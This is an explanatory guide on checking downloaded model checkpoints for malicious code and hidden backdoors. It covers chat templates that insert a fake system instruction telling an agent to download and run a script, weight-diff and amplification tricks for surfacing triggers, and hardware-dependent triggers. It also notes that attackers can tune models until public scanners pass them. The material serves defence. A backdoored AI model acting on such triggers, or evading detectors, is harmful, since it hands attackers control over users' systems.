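Looking for malicious code in the files takes less computation than any other check. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) loaded and ran 145,000 public models and recorded what each one did to the operating system. The median model took 12.3 seconds. They found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face, including one that gave the attacker remote control of the user's computer. Users can avoid much of this risk by choosing the safetensors format, which stores only weights and cannot run code when loaded. Any repository that requires permission to run its own Python code also warrants caution. *An Empirical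 Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 2 to 4% of models on three large hubs need this permission.

The user should also read the chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the text that the model receives. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five with malicious templates. All five used GGUF, a common format for running models locally, but models in safetensors format have chat templates too. In one group of models, a phrase in the user's message made the template insert a fake system instruction, which told an agent to download and run a script. This works like a backdoor with a trigger, but a detector that examines only the weights would miss it. An unexplained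 instruction in the template is enough reason to reject the checkpoint, but a normal template is not evidence that the weights are clean.

Next, the user can subtract the base model's weights from the suspect checkpoint's. This needs no graphics processor and should take minutes. It also tests the uploader's claim that the checkpoint was fine-tuned from that base model, because a real fine-tune has the same layer sizes as its base and mostly similar weights. If the two models have little in common, the claim is false, and the user has good reason to reject the checkpoint.

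If the description holds up, the user can check where the changes are. Zeng and colleagues recommend this comparison as a way to expose concentrated edits like those made by their Lazarus attack. If a handful of neurons are heavily altered, their outputs deserve a closer look. But broad changes don't rule out a backdoor, because ordinary fine-tuning can plant one too.

The same difference allows a simple experiment. The user builds a new model with the weights

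θ_base + α(θ − θ_base),

where θ holds the suspect's weights and an α above 1 exaggerates whatever the fine-tuning taught. zxsimon, in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, tried this on a model that somebody had backdoored as a puzzle. Only the feed-forward layers differed from the base model. When zxsimon amplified the difference and gave the model an empty chat template, it began writing out the golden ratio in words. This is one informal experiment on a model with a known backdoor, but it costs little to repeat. Strange output would be a clue to follow up, not proof of tampering.

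### Searching for a trigger or target

The next checks run the model many times, so they need a graphics processor. BAIT usually takes less than an hour for a model of this size, but the user has to read any suspicious text it reports. A command to delete files in that text would justify rejecting the model.

The user can then run the scanner developed by Bullwinkel and colleagues. It comes with two final tests, and the team notes that users could add others. For an agent, a useful addition would check whether any candidate makes the model issue a command that the task doesn't call for.

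A working trigger is stronger evidence than any anomaly score because the user can test it again on new prompts. The user should also try it on the base model. If the base model reacts the same way, the string may be an ordinary jailbreak, or the base model may have the backdoor too. If only the fine-tuned model reacts, and its stated purpose doesn't explain the reaction, the user should reject the checkpoint.

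An AI agent can also inspect the checkpoint, as in the audits by Zeng and colleagues. Those auditors did not have the base model, and having it would make the task easier, at least for edits that change only a few neurons.

Activation-matched finetuning takes more compute because the user has to train a second 8-billion-parameter model, and the resulting ranking of subjects only helps the user decide what to test next. Ranking thousands of random strings by their effect, as in the ToxScreen experiments, takes even more compute.

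Building a weight classifier could be worthwhile only for a company that screens many fine-tunes of the same base model, since checking each new one would then take very little effort.

### How often an alarm is right

Suppose that one in 1,000 fine-tuned models has a backdoor, and that a detector performs as well as Zeng and colleagues' weight-based detector, which had a detection rate of 91.4% and a false-positive rate of 9.7%. Among 100,000 models, it would flag about 91 of the 100 with a backdoor and about 9,690 of the 99,900 without one, so fewer than 1 in 100 flagged models would have a backdoor.

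In general, if π is the share of models with a backdoor, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, the chance that a flagged model has a backdoor is

πd / [πd + (1 − π)f].

The alarm makes a backdoor about nine times as likely, but the chance is still only 0.93% because it was very low to begin with. If the user had already put the chance at 1 in 10, for example because a few neurons had changed for no obvious reason, the same alarm would raise it to 51%. The 51% figure assumes that the detector responds to something other than what made the user suspicious.

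The test was small, so the true false-positive rate could be anywhere from 2% to 26%, which would make the share of correct alarms between 1 in 23 and 1 in 285. The GPT-6 Astra auditor looks better, since about 7% of its alarms would be correct, but that estimate depends heavily on the single clean checkpoint it flagged.

The scanner of Bullwinkel and colleagues flagged none of 13 clean models, but this sample is too small to rule out a high false-positive rate. A scanner with false-positive rate f would flag none of the 13 with probability (1 − f)¹³, which falls to 5% when f is about 21%. This is the one-sided 95% upper bound (the usual two-sided interval ends at about 25%). Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would require testing about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm. Even at a rate of 0.1%, only about half of the alarms would be correct if one model in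 1,000 had a backdoor.

The rate of 1 in 1,000 is an assumption. Ali and Case found 41 malicious models, or about 1 in 3,500, but those contained harmful code, and backdoors in the weights could be more or less common. If these backdoors were equally common, about 1 in 375 alarms from the weight-based detector would be correct.

An alarm from such a detector is therefore a reason to check the model again, but not to accuse the uploader. A user who can easily switch to another fine-tune might still discard the model, since they lose little if the alarm is false. A hub that blocked every flagged model would remove thousands of harmless ones.

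### Precision and hardware

The scan should use the same file, number format and type of chip as the finished application. Users often download a quantized version, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Its weights differ slightly from those of the original, so a scan of the original does not cover it.

Identical weights can behave differently on different chips. In November 2026, the security company CertiK gave a coding agent the greeting "hello Mr Andersen". The agent opened the Calculator program when its model ran on a Mac, but replied politely when the same model ran on an Nvidia A100 (CertiK, *Weight2Shell*, 2026). The weight files had matching hashes, which are digital fingerprints of their contents, and the model contained no check for the device's name.

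Chips can return different results for the same calculation because they round numbers and order additions differently. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the exact answer is 1, but one Nvidia chip returned 0.99999994 and another 0.99999905. Such differences are usually harmless, but the team built image classifiers that gave a chosen picture different labels on different Nvidia chips. This worked for nearly every pair of chips they tried, in three number formats.

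A scan on a rented server could miss a backdoor that is active only on the user's laptop. Subtracting the base model's weights from the checkpoint's gives the same result on any machine, but it doesn't show how the model will behave on a particular chip. Software settings that change the order of calculations should be the same in the scan as in the finished application.

### What a clean scan covers

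If the weight-based detector does not flag the model in the example, the chance of a backdoor falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10,500. But the detection rate of 91.4% applies only to Lazarus edits. If half of all backdoors are of other kinds, and the detector flags those no more often than clean models, the chance falls only to about 1 in 1,800.

Attackers can also run a public detector and change their model until it passes. Ali and Case assume attackers do this with malware scanners, and nothing prevents them from doing the same with backdoor scanners.

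A clean result also applies only to the exact files that the user scanned. For two of the models that Düzgün found, the attacker's first upload had a hidden program at the end of the file. Days later, the attacker changed the chat templates so that the models would output a request for users to run the command that unpacked the program. Users should record the hashes of the files they scanned and repeat the scan after every update. A digital signature shows who signed the files and whether anyone has changed them since, but, as Zeng and colleagues point out, it does not show that the model is safe.

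A model that passes several different checks is reasonable to use where a hidden behavior could do little damage, such as for drafting text that a person will read. But passing those checks does not justify giving an agent unsupervised access to passwords or production systems. Zeng and colleagues advise users to give an agent access to these only when it needs them, and to log its commands, file changes and network connections. Microsoft recommends using its scanner alongside other defenses.

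### What model hubs scan for

Hugging Face, the largest hub, scans every file for malware whenever someone uploads a change, according to its *Malware Scanning* page. It also looks for leaked passwords and for dangerous code in pickle files, an older format that can run programs when loaded. Outside companies provide further scans, including one, described in Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*, that checks model files for malicious code. None of these documented scans tests whether the model has learned to respond to a trigger. A file marked "ok" has passed a malware scan, and a verified badge confirms which organization owns an account.

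Other hubs do less screening. Siddiq and colleagues found no documented automatic scanning at ModelScope, OpenCSG or PyTorch Hub. At OpenMMLab, which is much smaller, people review each contribution.

In a security report, "backdoor" may not refer to a model's weights. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) studied 16,977 models flagged in a database that Hugging Face uses. In that database, a backdoor is a hidden change to a network's architecture that alters its output for certain inputs. In 2024, Dang, an executive at the security company HiddenLayer, described the "backdoor detection" in Microsoft's model catalog as a search for signs such as code execution and network calls. A separate check examined the models' layers and numbers for tampering. Neither check then covered models that customers imported directly from Hugging Face.

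Malware scanners also miss some malicious models. Of the 41 malicious models that Ali and Case found, four scanners detected between 29% and 93%. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, detected 56%. The model that gave attackers remote control went undetected for three days and had 108 downloads when the team found it. Dobler (2026) reported in *Hugging Face sperrt fünf KI-Modelle mit versteckten Befehlen für Schadsoftware* that Düzgün's five models had 2,428 downloads and that Hugging Face had blocked them by November 29.

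Warnings don't always stop people from using a model. Nguyen and colleagues found references to 3,757 of the flagged models in public software projects. In the recurring code patterns they examined, they saw no evidence that developers checked where a model came from. Zeng and colleagues want hubs to compare each fine-tuned model with its declared base, and to display its origin and audit status before anyone can download it. They also want hubs to tell users that passing an audit does not guarantee safe behavior.
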